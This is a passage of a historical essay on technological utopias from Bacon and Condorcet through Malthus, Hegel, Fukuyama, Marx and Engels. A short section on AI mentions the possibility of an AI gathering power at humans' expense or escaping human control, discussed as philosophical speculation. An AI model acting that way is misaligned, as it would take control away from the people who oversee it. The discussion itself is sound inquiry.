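# Technological Utopias and Their Risks, from Hegel and Marx to Superintelligence

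## What a technological utopia is, and where the idea began

A technological utopia is an ideal society made possible by advances in science and technology. Its supporters usually expect machines and medicine to end want, shorten or abolish work, cure disease and lengthen life. They also expect the conflicts caused by scarcity to fade as scarcity does. The idea took shape in Europe between about 1620 and 1800. In the nineteenth century, Hegel and Marx tied human progress to a theory of history. Communist governments later tried to plan and build a perfected society, and some of the people now developing artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to create one. Critics have objected for almost as long as the idea has existed, arguing that abundance eventually destroys itself, that nobody can design a whole society in advance, or that power over nature gives some people power over others.

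### Utopia, technological utopianism and techno-optimism

The word "utopia" comes from the English lawyer and statesman Thomas More, who published a book of that name in 1516. The Center for Thomas More Studies (2023) explains it as a pun. The Greek *ou-topos* means "no place", but a listener can also hear *eu-topos*, "good place". More's original title, *Nusquama*, had only the first meaning. The early editions opened with a poem that prefers the happier one: its pretended author, Anemolius, in *A Short Meter of Utopia*, boasts that the island outdoes Plato's ideal city and deserves the name Eutopie. (His own name comes from the Greek for "windy", so readers had some warning.)

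The people of More's island live well because they hold no private property and share the work, so their utopia rests on institutions more than on machines. The word has since taken on darker associations. In the introduction to *Open Utopia* (2012), his edition of More's book, Stephen Duncombe called utopia "a hard sell in the twenty-first century" because people remember the horrors of the attempts to build one.

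Technological utopianism is the belief that advances in technology can and should bring about an ideal society. In 1977, the philosopher Bernard Gendron set out its modern form in four steps: technology is going through a revolution, the growth that follows will last, lasting growth will end economic scarcity, and the end of scarcity will end every major social evil. The last step is the hardest to defend, because someone could accept the first three and still expect people to fight over status or religion.

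Techno-optimism is a weaker view than utopianism. It holds that technology will, on balance, make life much better. Someone who expects vaccines and cheap electricity to improve the next century, but politics to remain as quarrelsome as ever, is a techno-optimist but not a utopian. John Danaher defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. Peter Königs, replying to him, contrasted this with the simpler view that technology makes things better. If technology improved the world from terrible to merely bad, the simpler view would be true but Danaher's definition would not be met, because good would still not prevail. As Königs notes, Danaher thought strong forms of techno-optimism were hard to justify and defended only a modest version that depends on what people choose to do. The weaker definition, improvement on balance, is more useful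 here because it keeps optimism distinct from utopianism.

### Removing evils, perfecting society and the direction of history

Writers on both sides often fail to separate claims that need quite different evidence. The most modest claim is that technology can remove particular evils. We can accept this without a theory of society, because vaccination ended smallpox after it had killed people for centuries.

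Saying that technology can perfect society as a whole is a much larger claim than saying it can cure particular evils. Curing separate evils, however many, would not prove it, because removing one evil can make another worse, and because some conflicts may come from people wanting incompatible things. An even larger claim is that history is bound to produce the perfected society. John Passmore, in *The Perfectibility of Man*, recalled a famous Moscow physicist telling him that the Soviet Union was bound to become a perfect country with perfect people, simply as a matter of logic. This kind of belief changes how people weigh harms, because they think the only thing left to decide is how fast to get there, and they see opponents as a delay.

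Eighteenth-century writers often used the word "perfectibility" for the claim that human beings and societies can improve without a fixed limit. The claim does not imply that they will ever become perfect.

The prospect of far more capable AI has revived these old questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Earlier utopians had to assume that human researchers would keep finding cures and inventions. A superintelligence could take over that research, and perhaps also the design of still better machines, in a runaway process that theorists call an intelligence explosion. Disease, ageing and scarcity then start to look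 like problems that enough intelligence could solve.

### From Bacon's laboratory to Godwin's perfected mind

The English statesman Francis Bacon supplied the research programme. In *The Great Instauration* (1620), he blamed human ignorance on the mind's failure to use the aids available to it, and proposed to test whether its "commerce" with nature could be restored to its original perfection. In *The New Atlantis*, which he wrote around 1623 and his executor published in 1627, he imagined what organised research might achieve. European sailors reach an unknown island, Bensalem, where the most prized institution is Salomon's House, a centre for research. Its stated purpose is the knowledge of causes and "the effecting of all things possible".

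Bacon's institute has caves for making artificial metals, towers for watching the weather, orchards where fruit ripens out of season, and a "water of paradise" that prolongs life. Its fellows test poisons and surgery on animals to learn what they might do to the human body. They have boats that travel under water and some ability to fly. Twelve of the thirty-six fellows travel abroad in disguise to collect books and experiments. The other twenty-four work in groups of three, which search the literature, run new trials, tabulate results, look for practical uses, plan further experiments and draw general laws from all the findings. The fellows also meet to decide which inventions to publish, and they keep some secret under oath, even from the state.

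That last arrangement raises a question of government that Bacon never took up. According to the preface in *The works of Francis Bacon, lord chancellor of England*, he had also meant to write a frame of laws for the best commonwealth. The story, one of the earliest technological utopias, describes how its laboratory is staffed but breaks off without those laws.

René Descartes stated the aim more bluntly in the sixth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He proposed a practical philosophy that would let people understand fire, water, air and the stars as well as craftsmen understand their trades, and would make people "masters and possessors of nature", though he softened the phrase with "as it were". He cared most about health, and thought medicine might even free people from the weakness of old age. "Mastery of nature" has since become the usual name for bringing natural processes,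 including those of the human body, under deliberate control.

The marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and supporter of the Revolution, turned the idea into a forecast of the whole human future in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, better known as the *Sketch*. He wrote it while hiding from an arrest warrant. He died in a prison cell in 1794, and the book appeared the next year. It divides history into ten epochs. The ninth begins with Descartes, whose influence Condorcet treated as the start of a revolution in human destiny, and the tenth lies in the future.

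In the last chapter, titled *Future Progress of Man* in the English translation, Condorcet defended forecasting. He argued that natural science relies on constant laws, and that if human faculties also develop by constant laws, past progress is evidence about future progress, with as much certainty as the observations allow. He hoped for equality between nations, growing equality within each nation, and the improvement of human beings. He also wanted equal rights for women. Savers would use the mathematics of probability to pool their risks, so that the old, widows and orphans had an income. Schooling would free people from dependence on experts, and machines would raise output while cutting labour. He expected these causes to strengthen one another. More equal schooling would make industry more equal, which would even out fortunes, and more equal fortunes would in turn widen schooling.

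Condorcet did not expect inequality to vanish completely, and he thought it would be dangerous to try to eliminate it. But he believed that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue by an unbreakable chain, and that every vice and crime originated in bad laws, institutions or prejudices. He condemned the slave trade and the "treachery" of European colonists, yet he wrote calmly in his forecast that some peoples might "wholly disappear" as civilisation reached them.

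Condorcet's boldest prediction was that medicine would end contagious disease, and that in time people would die only from accidents or from a slow decay that arrived later and later. They would never be immortal, but their lifespan might grow "indefinitely", which he said could mean two things. Lifespan might keep rising towards a ceiling it never reaches. If it gained ten years in one century, five in the next, two and a half in the next and so on, it would never gain more than twenty years in all. Or it might eventually pass any given figure, as it would if it gained ten years every century. Condorcet admitted that he did not know which case applied.

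In England, William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, expected progress to come more from reason than from technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) traces the argument of his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). Godwin held that experience forms character, and that government shapes experience more than anything else does. He also believed that people who clearly perceive a moral truth will act on it. Since understanding can improve without limit, he reasoned, so can conduct, and government will gradually become unnecessary.

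Godwin then extended the argument to the body. He reasoned that since thought already moves the hand and strong emotion quickens the heart, the will might come to control processes that are now involuntary, and eventually ageing. He granted that people would have to conquer sleep first. He offered this as conjecture and said that his main case did not depend on it. He cut the more utopian passages from later editions, after reading Hume persuaded him that people act from feeling rather than judgement.

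### Malthus's reply

Godwin and Condorcet had both foreseen the objection that a happy society's population would grow until it starved. Godwin answered that three quarters of the habitable earth was uncultivated, and that the problem was countless centuries away. Condorcet also thought it was remote, and added that by then people would limit births because they would understand that they owed their descendants happiness, not just existence.

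Thomas Malthus, a young clergyman, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population had already exceeded what the food supply could support. The book began as a dispute with his father, whom Rogers State University describes as a great admirer of Rousseau. Malthus assumed that people need food to live and that the passion between the sexes will stay nearly as it is. He inferred from the United States, where land was plentiful and people married early, that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years. He supposed for the sake of argument that food production could rise by the amount of the present harvest every twenty-five years, though he thought this was far more than was possible.

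Malthus argued that population grows geometrically, by multiplication, and food arithmetically, by addition. If a country starts with P people and just enough food for them, then after *n* periods of twenty-five years it has P × 2ⁿ people and food for P × (1 + *n*). He did this calculation for Britain, whose population he put at seven million.

| Years from start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food can support (millions) | People without food (millions) |
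|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

He knew that the seventy-seven million could never exist. He argued that something must always hold the population down, and the only checks he saw were vice and misery, such as hunger and disease. In practice he expected a cycle. Population grows slightly faster than the food supply, wages fall, bread becomes more expensive, and the poor put off marriage. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to farm more land. Once the food supply catches up, families grow again and the distress returns.

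Malthus used the same reasoning against Godwin in a thought experiment. He imagined that the ideal society already existed, with no war, no private property, healthy homes and food shared according to need. Nothing discourages early marriage in this society, so the population doubles in twenty-five years. By the fiftieth year there are twenty-eight million people and food for only twenty-one million. People begin to hide grain and put their own survival ahead of benevolence, and the community restores private property and harsh punishments to protect the harvest. Godwin had blamed human institutions for nearly all vice and misery, but if Malthus was right, plenty would bring misery back even without bad institutions.

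The argument is valid, and as late as 1966 the economist Austin Robinson, in a foreword to Malthus's *Essay*, called it a tract for the times. Some of its premises have held up better than others. Malthus calculated that over two and a quarter centuries, or from 1798 to 2023, an unchecked population would multiply 512 times and food ten times. The world's actual population multiplied about eight times, to roughly eight billion, and food per head rose, helped by synthetic fertiliser and better crop varieties. Food output must therefore have grown more than eightfold, which is about the increase Malthus had granted only for the sake of argument.

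Malthus was wrong that population invariably grows wherever food allows it. The average woman worldwide had about five children in the early 1960s and has a little over two now, and births have fallen below replacement in most of the rich countries, where food is most abundant. The passion between the sexes has presumably not changed much, but contraception means that it no longer has to lead to births. This is close to the remedy that Condorcet had hinted at and that Malthus dismissed as unnatural. Malthus himself softened his position in his second edition, in 1803, which added "moral restraint", meaning later marriage and chastity before it, as a check on population that involved neither vice nor misery. His argument still refutes the assumption that behaviour will stay the same as plenty arrives, but it does not show that behaviour must change for the worse.

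Malthus had another objection, which did not depend on population. He thought Condorcet and Godwin confused a limit that nobody can locate with the absence of a limit. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs and kept getting them smaller. No one could name the smallest possible head, yet Malthus was sure it would never be as small as a rat's. He also doubted that the natural span of human life had lengthened since records began.

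Condorcet was right that the average length of life would increase. It has more than doubled worldwide since 1800, largely because far fewer children die. The maximum has increased much less, and nobody has a verified age above 122. Malthus was a little unfair to Condorcet, who had said that a limit might exist. But Malthus's distinction between an unknown limit and no limit is sound. It applies equally to the belief that history must end in a perfected society, because a long record of progress cannot by itself show that progress must continue.

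## Hegel: history as the growth of freedom

Condorcet inferred future progress from past progress, and Malthus showed how weak that inference can be. The German philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) offered a different reason to expect progress. He thought history has an aim, which is freedom rather than comfort or long life. He was interested in machines and the control of nature mostly because of how they affect the people who use them.

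### One is free, some are free, all are free

Hegel lectured on world history in Berlin in the 1820s. In the introduction to those lectures, which Robert S. Hartman translated into English as *Reason in History* (1953), he described history as the development of "Spirit". The word covers what human beings produce as thinking creatures, such as law, religion, art and government, though Hegel also saw something divine in it. He contrasted Spirit with matter, which has weight, meaning that it tends towards a centre outside itself. Spirit has its centre in itself, and Hegel called this self-dependence freedom.

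He then argued that people cannot be free without knowing that they are. Those who do not know it will accept despots and keep slaves. Freedom therefore grows as people come to understand that they have it, and Hegel defined world history as "the progress of the consciousness of freedom". In the ancient East, he said, people knew only that one person is free, and even that person was a despot who followed his whims. The Greeks and Romans knew that some are free, but they kept slaves, and not even Plato or Aristotle saw that human beings as such are free. The Germanic peoples of Europe learned from Christianity that all are free. Hegel admitted that slavery did not end when Europe converted. He thought that most of history consisted of the slow work of applying the principle to laws and governments.

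Hegel thought people are free when they live under rational laws that they recognise as their own, not when they do as they like, which he called caprice. He therefore saw the state as the place where freedom becomes real, and called it the divine Idea on earth. The danger is that a government can use this definition of freedom to tell dissenters that obeying makes them free.

In his introduction, Hegel told his students that he was only assuming all this, and that his wider philosophy or the study of history would have to confirm it. The historical evidence is mixed. He put all of Asia into one category, and Christian Europeans ran the Atlantic slave trade long after they had supposedly learned that everyone is free. Still, the belief that nobody may own another person was once rare, and it is now law in almost every country. That is progress in something like Hegel's sense, but it does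 not show that the progress was necessary.

### The cunning of reason

Hardly anyone in history has aimed at freedom for all, so Hegel had to explain how it could advance. He argued that people advance it unintentionally by acting on selfish passions. He compared this to building a house. The builder uses fire to melt iron, wind to fan the fire and water to turn the wheels that cut the wood, and the finished house then keeps out wind, rain and fire. Similarly, people who pursue their own interests build up a system of law that restrains them. Julius Caesar, for example, fought to protect his position against his rivals. His victory made him sole ruler, which Hegel believed was what Rome and the world needed at the time. Hegel called this process "the cunning of Reason", because people's passions serve a purpose they know nothing about, while the people themselves suffer the harm.

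In Hegel's account, people suffer greatly for the growth of freedom. He called history a "slaughter-bench" for the happiness of peoples and said that its happy periods were blank pages. Some of his remarks seem to excuse this suffering. He wrote that individuals are mostly too trifling to weigh against the universal, that a great man must trample many an innocent flower, and that the actual world is as it ought to be.

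But Hegel also held that human beings are ends in themselves, because they share in the reason that history brings about, and that nobody's morality or religion is merely a means. A shepherd's conscience has the same infinite value as a scholar's. This limit covers only a person's inner moral life, however, so it would not protect the shepherd from being killed by Caesar's army, even though he would keep his infinite value.

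A better defence of Hegel is that the cunning of reason explains events only in hindsight. He thought great men sensed what their age needed but had no idea of history's larger purpose, so they could not have used it as an excuse. His theory tries to explain how some good came out of past crimes, and does not justify new ones committed for a future someone claims to foresee. Even so, it does not show that freedom needed the terrible suffering that came before it, and if the suffering was necessary, the victims never agreed to it.

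### What the servant learns from work

In 1807, Hegel had already written about the value of reshaping nature, in a passage of *The Phenomenology of Mind* about a master and a servant. He began by claiming that people need recognition from someone else who is free to become fully aware of themselves as free. When two people meet, each tries to prove that freedom matters more to them than life, so they fight to the death. If one dies, the survivor gains nothing, since the dead cannot recognise anyone. If one gives in, the winner becomes the master and the loser his servant.

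The master enjoys the goods the servant prepares and never has to struggle with the raw materials himself. But he wanted recognition from an equal, and he now gets it from someone he treats as a tool, so it is worth little to him.

The servant's position is more promising. The fear of death has shaken his attachment to everything he took for granted, and service has taught him to hold back his desires. His labour, which Hegel described as "desire restrained and checked", gives things a lasting shape instead of using them up, as when a carpenter works wood. When the servant looks at the finished object, he sees his own thinking in a durable form and realises that he has "a mind of his own". Hegel thought that the fear and the discipline were as necessary as the work, because without them skill is only a kind of cleverness.

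Scholars disagree about what the passage describes. According to the Cambridge Blog, Marxists, not Marx himself, made the servant's reversal of fortune a central message of the book. Some recent scholars think the passage has nothing to do with social history, and some read it as a struggle within a single mind, between reason and the lower faculties. If it does describe real servitude, the servant's victory is limited, because the master still owns whatever the servant makes.

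The passage nevertheless raises a problem for technological utopians. If people come to know themselves by reshaping the world, a society in which machines do all the work puts everyone in the master's position, enjoying things they had no part in making. The worry is real but not decisive, because people who no longer need to work could still build boats or grow vegetables, without a master. Hegel might have replied that hobbies don't discipline people the way necessary work does.

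### Machines, wants and poverty

Hegel briefly predicted automation in section 198 of the *Philosophy of Right*, which he finished in 1820, as part of his discussion of the modern economy. When workers divide a job between them, each has a simpler task, becomes more skilled at it and produces more. They also come to depend on one another for everything else they need. The work becomes more and more mechanical, until a person can "step aside and install machines in his place". The thesis *Machine Automation and the Critique of Abstract Labor* argues that Hegel hoped for this outcome because he believed repetitive factory work deadened the people who did it. On that reading, he welcomed machines because they would spare people labour that teaches them nothing, which is compatible with his praise of the servant's craft.

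Hegel did not think machines would bring abundance, because human needs, unlike those of animals, multiply without end. People want both to keep up with their neighbours and to stand out from them, and both desires create new wants. He said that what the English call "comfort" is inexhaustible, because any comfort can come to seem uncomfortable. The new needs, he added, are suggested to everyone else by those who hope to profit from them. But he also noted that people who use many different things feel less urgency about any one of them. Still, if wants grow with output, and some of them are for more than other people have, no amount of output will end competition.

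Hegel also thought that a society could have too many goods and still have masses of poor people. He traced misery to the way an expanding economy works, rather than to a shortage of food, as Malthus had. As industry grows and fortunes accumulate, the workers tied to narrow jobs become dependent and poor. Some sink below the standard of living their society regards as a minimum, lose their self-respect, and come to resent the rich and the government. Hegel called them a "rabble", but he also said that poverty in a society, unlike hardship in nature, is a wrong that one class does to another.

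Hegel considered two remedies for poverty and rejected both. The rich or public foundations could support the poor directly, but then the poor would live without working, which would damage their independence and self-respect. Giving them work instead would increase the supply of goods, when the problem was already that there were more goods than customers who could pay for them. He concluded that "despite an excess of wealth civil society is not rich enough" to prevent extreme poverty. He expected such a society to look for foreign markets and found colonies, which moves the problem elsewhere without solving it.

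His dilemma is weaker than he made it look. Wages turn workers into customers, and modern welfare states pay for pensions and unemployment insurance on a scale he never saw, without turning most recipients into a rabble. But he was right that producing more goods does not by itself determine who gets them, which weakens any argument that better machines alone will end poverty.

### Was Hegel a utopian?

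In the preface to the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel argued that philosophy should try to understand what exists, not design a state "as it ought to be". Alluding to Aesop's fable about an athlete who boasts of a huge jump he once made at Rhodes, he said that a philosopher can no more leap out of his own time than jump over Rhodes. He also said that philosophy comes too late to give the world instructions. He wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand a way of life only once it has grown old.

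The preface also contains his notorious claim that "what is rational is real; and what is real is rational". Hegel distinguished what is truly real from what merely happens to exist, so he was not approving of everything that exists, as a careless reading might suggest. He described parts of Roman family law, for example, as completely unreasonable even though they had clear historical causes. He did not design an ideal society, and his method left no room for doing so.

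Those who call him a utopian point to his philosophy of history instead. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), the philosopher Yuk Hui cites Karl Löwith's argument that modern philosophies of history, beginning with Hegel's, turned the Christian expectation of the end of the world into a goal within history. Hans Blumenberg replied that this argument misses what was new in modern thought. VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines* traces transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, partly to Hegel by way of the science-fiction writer Olaf Stapledon. Much of its case rests on similarities between passages, which are weak evidence of influence.

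The best-known version of the claim comes from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. He read all of history through the master and servant passage, as a struggle for recognition that ends when a universal state recognises every citizen as an equal. He believed history had ended in principle in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena and spread the ideas of the French Revolution.

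Hegel's own words support this only in part. He did think that his age had grasped the final principle, since nobody can add to "all are free". But Herbert Marcuse pointed out in *Reason and Revolution* (1941) that Hegel closed his account of history by saying that consciousness has reached this point. Marcuse remarked that this "hardly sounds like an end". He thought that if Hegel had announced the end of anything, it was the end of the middle class's part in history. Hegel seems to have believed in a direction and a highest principle without promising a perfect society, or even a happy one. Marx, who replaced Hegel's development of ideas with a development of production, promised much more. Karl Popper later attacked both men for prophesying.

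### Fukuyama and the end of science

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama revived Kojève's reading in 1989, as communism was collapsing in eastern Europe. The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* explains that by "History" he meant the progressive evolution of political and economic institutions. Events would go on, but no better system would replace liberal democracy. The Claremont Review of Books' *Natural Right and Biotechnology* attributes this view to his belief that human nature includes lasting desires, including those for material comfort and recognition, which only liberal democracy can fully satisfy.

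The argument depends on human nature staying the same. In 1999, Fukuyama conceded that he could not refute one objection, that history cannot end while science continues, because biology may give people the power to change human nature. A political system that suits our present desires might not suit different ones, and a government might prefer to change people's desires. BioEdge's *A Bioethics Challenge at the End of History* reports that in a later afterword he listed this power among four threats to liberal democracy, alongside Islam, global governance and failed states.

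Fukuyama tried to answer the objection in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). The book starts from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which breeding and drugs keep everyone healthy and content. Fukuyama argued that these people have lost their humanity, and that human rights rest on human nature. He concluded that governments should allow biotechnology that treats disease and restrict its use for enhancement. The Claremont reviewer was sympathetic but found him vague about what human nature is. Fukuyama rejected the reviewer's list of twenty natural desires as too controversial, then appealed to the same desires himself. A deeper difficulty is that human nature includes cruelty and Alzheimer's disease as well as love, so a trait can be natural without being worth keeping.

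### Hegel and artificial intelligence

Samuel Hammond uses Hegel to make a hopeful case about AI in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024). He thinks history has a direction because reasoning people can build their institutions deliberately, not because the universe has a plan. He takes from Hegel the idea that autonomy depends on recognition by others. He argues that if developers trained an AI among other agents and taught it to see humans as equal subjects, cooperating with humans would become part of its identity, and it would have no urge to treat them as obstacles or gather power at their expense.

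The argument is weakest at its "if", because nobody has a reliable method for giving an AI that attitude or for checking that it has it. Hegel's story is also less reassuring than Hammond suggests, because the master needs recognition as much as anyone does and still enslaves the other person. By Hegel's reckoning, people took thousands of years to learn that domination doesn't satisfy this need. Hammond does accept that an AI might come to pursue autonomy for its own sake.

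Jensen Suther, in *Hegel against the machines* (2023), draws the opposite lesson. He takes from Hegel the view that intelligence begins with life. A lion sees a gazelle as prey because it has its own purpose, to stay alive and flourish as a lion, whereas iron rusts in the damp without intending anything. Human reason is a more reflective way of being an animal, in which we live by shared norms that we can question and revise. A language model has only the objectives people give it. Suther concludes that nobody can create artificial intelligence without creating artificial life. An essay in Aeon draws nearly the reverse conclusion from Kant and Hegel, that if we can analyse freedom into its parts, we might be able to rebuild it in a machine.

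Suther was writing about the models of 2023, but his argument concerns what intelligence is, so better performance by later models does not by itself refute it. For the same reason, we can infer little from it about what AI can do. A system with no purposes of its own might still find cures and run factories, which is all a technological utopia requires of it. If Suther is right, such a machine would lack a life and a point of view, but people could still use it to transform society or do great harm.

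Hui accepts only part of Hegel. He agrees with the philosopher Gotthard Günther that cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, put Hegel's logic into practice, because self-correction is a basic form of reflection. But he wants to abandon the picture of history as moving towards a final event, which he finds in Kojève and Fukuyama and in predictions of a technological singularity, when machine intelligence escapes human control. He would rather treat machines as prostheses that extend what people can do, and leave room for many futures. This is sensible advice about how to imagine the future, but it doesn't settle whether AI will escape human control. That depends on how the machines behave and who builds them, which people can investigate without a theory of where history is going.

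## Marx and Engels: freedom through machines and abundance

Karl Marx (1818–1883) kept Hegel's idea that history moves towards freedom, but he explained the movement by how people produce what they need to live. He and Friedrich Engels (1820–1895), who worked for years in his family's cotton firm, argued that privately owned industry was creating the means to free everyone from toil, but would go through repeated crises until its workers took it over.

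Marx and Engels thought communism had to be preceded by abundance. In their manuscript *The German Ideology* (1845–46), they warned that without highly developed industry, communism would only make want general, and the fight over necessities would bring back "all the old filthy business". In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels argued that while work took up nearly everyone's time, only a small class could be free to govern, study or make art. He thought class rule had therefore once had some justification, but that modern machinery had removed it.

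### Competition, machines and profit

Marx measured the value of a good by the labour it takes to make with normal methods, including the labour already spent on materials and machines. Suppose a basket of food and clothing takes eight hours of labour to make, and a new machine cuts this to two. The first factory to install the machine can sell baskets for slightly less than eight hours' worth while spending only two, so it makes a large extra profit. Its rivals copy it, and a basket is then worth only two hours. A factory that still spends eight hours on each basket goes bankrupt. As Engels put it, competition turns the "limitless perfectibility of machinery" into a law that every industrialist must obey "under penalty of ruin".

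Machines also reduce the working time needed to cover a wage. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx held that an employer buys a worker's ability to work, and that its value depends on the value of the goods the worker lives on. If a worker lives on half a basket a day and works eight hours, the old method takes four hours to cover the wage and leaves four for the employer. Marx called those last four hours surplus labour and regarded them as the source of profit. With the machine, one hour covers the wage and seven are surplus, but the worker eats no better and has no more free time. Marx gave a similar example in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, in which a worker who once needed half a day to earn a living now needs a quarter, but still works the full day and gives three quarters of it to the employer.

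On this theory, workers can become better off while their share shrinks. If they win a whole basket each, they eat twice as well, yet their wage has fallen from four hours' worth of labour to two. Profit is limited, however, because nobody can get more than eight hours' labour out of an eight-hour day. Making labour four times as productive raised the surplus from four hours to seven, but quadrupling productivity again would raise it only to seven and three quarters.

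Here is the same example with eight people, who each live on half a basket a day while they work for an owner.

| | Old method, private owner | Machine, owner keeps all eight | Machine, owner dismisses six | Machine, common ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at work | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Hours each works a day | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Baskets made | 8 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Baskets for the workers | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
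| Baskets for the owner | 4 | 28 | 7 | 0 |
| Value of the owner's baskets, in hours | 32 | 56 | 14 | 0 |

An owner who keeps all the workers has twenty-eight baskets to sell, but their wages buy only four. If the owner dismisses six of them, the surplus is worth less than it was before the machine arrived, and those six have no wages to spend. Owners can buy some of the surplus from one another as luxuries or new machinery, but new machinery produces more goods. Engels argued that markets could not grow as fast as output. He counted a general crisis about every ten years since 1825, with the sixth under way in 1877. Hegel had described the same surplus of goods alongside poverty, and Engels added that it would keep getting worse.

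Under common ownership, the same eight baskets take two hours' work from each person. Even if half the output goes to replacing machines, running schools and supporting the sick, everyone still eats as well as before for a quarter of the work. They could also work longer and have more goods. Marx argued that they would decide this together, whereas a private owner has to use the saved time to make more profit or lose to a rival who does.

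### The *Fragment on Machines*

In the *Fragment on Machines*, a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, Marx imagined this process near its end. Workers no longer make things themselves but stand beside an automatic system as its "watchman and regulator", and output depends less on their hours than on the state of science. He wrote that society's accumulated knowledge, which he called the "general intellect", had become a direct force of production. According to *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, he took the idea from an 1824 book by the socialist William Thompson, who had already warned that knowledge built into machines could become a power hostile to workers.

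Marx called capital, the wealth that owners invest to gain more wealth, a "moving contradiction" because it pushes labour time towards a minimum while labour time remains the measure and source of wealth. He concluded that once labour is no longer the main source of wealth, production for exchange "breaks down" and people can measure wealth in free time. He quoted an anonymous 1821 pamphlet, according to which a nation is truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day rather than twelve.

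Marx distinguished a machine from its use as capital. He argued that a machine would still be useful if nobody used it to profit from wage labour, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. A machine that makes workers dependent on its owner could therefore give them free time if they owned it.

The breakdown is the least secure step in the argument. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that when Marx wrote the fragment he had not yet worked out the concept of relative surplus value, the profit employers gain when the goods workers live on become cheaper. Once he had it, in *Capital*, he could explain why employers benefit when labour per basket falls, as the second column of the table shows. *Marx against Marx* likewise treats the fragment as out of step with his main thought.

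Marx later gave a different reason for decline. He measured the rate of profit as s / (c + v), where s is surplus labour, c is spending on machines and materials, and v is wages. The hours people work limit s, so if c keeps growing faster than those hours, the rate must eventually fall. But better methods also make machines cheaper, so c need not keep growing. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if firms adopt only methods that cut their costs, and real wages stay the same, the average rate of profit will not fall. Most economists also reject the premise that profit comes only from labour. A factory with no workers could still make money if its owner had a patent or a site that competitors lacked.

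Workers also gained free time without common ownership. In rich countries, full-time workers worked about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work fewer than 2,000 now, and their wages buy many times more. Much of the cut in hours came through unions and laws, which fits Marx's view that machines alone would not shorten the working day. He had welcomed Britain's ten-hour law of 1847. Still, workers have gained far more leisure under private ownership than his argument suggests, though output per hour has grown much faster than leisure has.

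### What people would do with the time

In *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published from Marx's drafts in 1894, Marx divided life into two realms. People will always have to work to live, so that part of life remains a "realm of necessity". They can be free within it only by managing their dealings with nature together, with the least effort and in decent conditions. The "realm of freedom" begins beyond it, where people develop their abilities as an end in itself. The first requirement is a shorter working day, and Marx used figures to show how society could achieve one. If insurance and growth take three hours of work a day, the working day is six hours when meeting people's needs takes three, and twelve when it takes nine.

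*The German Ideology* contains Marx's best-known picture of such a life. Under private ownership, he wrote, a person has to remain a hunter, a fisherman or a herdsman to keep a livelihood. In a communist society, someone could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and write criticism after dinner, without making any of these a profession. Marx's complaint was about work that people cannot leave. People could still choose to specialise, as surgeons would need to, although the passage looks naive about skill. He thought people who had used their free time to learn would return to production more capable, but he did not share the French socialist Charles Fourier's hope that all work could become play.

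In *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx explained how a communist society might share out goods. In its first phase, each worker would receive a certificate for the hours worked, less a deduction for common funds, and exchange it for goods that had taken that many hours to make. Marx saw that this would still be unfair. Strong workers can do more than weak ones, and two people with equal certificates live differently if only one has children to support. Only in a higher phase could society adopt the rule "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". By then, goods would be plentiful, the division between mental and physical labour would have vanished, and work would have become "life's prime want".

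That last condition is hard to reconcile with the two realms. If necessary work remains a burden, some people may leave it to others, because they will receive what they need either way. Even if machines could reduce this work from eight hours to two, someone would still have to decide who does unpleasant jobs such as cleaning the sewers.

### Why they refused to draw blueprints

Marx and Engels said little more than this about the future, on principle. Engels admired three earlier socialists, Henri de Saint-Simon, Fourier and Robert Owen, but called them utopians. Of the three, Owen achieved the most in practice. At his cotton mill in New Lanark, Scotland, people worked ten and a half hours a day, while his competitors demanded thirteen or fourteen. He opened infant schools, paid full wages through a four-month stoppage, and still made large profits. He calculated that his village of 2,500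 people produced as much as 600,000 would have done half a century earlier, and asked where the extra wealth had gone. He later lost his fortune on communist colonies in America.

Engels thought the utopians had treated socialism as a truth for a genius to discover. In their view, that genius could just as well have been born 500 years earlier, when no machinery existed to support the plan. Engels said the utopians then tried to impose socialism from outside, through propaganda and model communities, and that their plans became more fanciful as they added detail. "Scientific" socialism would instead study the forces already changing society. In *The German Ideology*, Marx had called communism "the real movement which abolishes the present state of things", rather than an ideal for reality to match.

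This is sensible, since nobody in 1850 could have planned a modern hospital, let alone a whole economy. But even if industry makes a new society possible, people still have to choose its institutions, and even Marx had to design some, such as the labour certificates. technosphere.blog's *Marx's technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism* attributes many of the disasters that followed socialist revolutions to the lack of a concrete vision. The claim to be scientific also depends on the forecast being correct, but the first lasting communist revolutions took place in Russia and China, not in the most industrial countries.

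### Whether power would disappear with class

Engels expected the state to die out. He defined it as an organisation that one class uses to hold down another. Once the workers seized the factories in the name of society, he argued, there would be no classes left and so nobody to hold down. Seizing the factories would therefore be the state's first act on behalf of everyone and its last independent act. After that, "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". People would still have to run railways and decide how much steel to make, but he thought these tasks were technical and would not need police.

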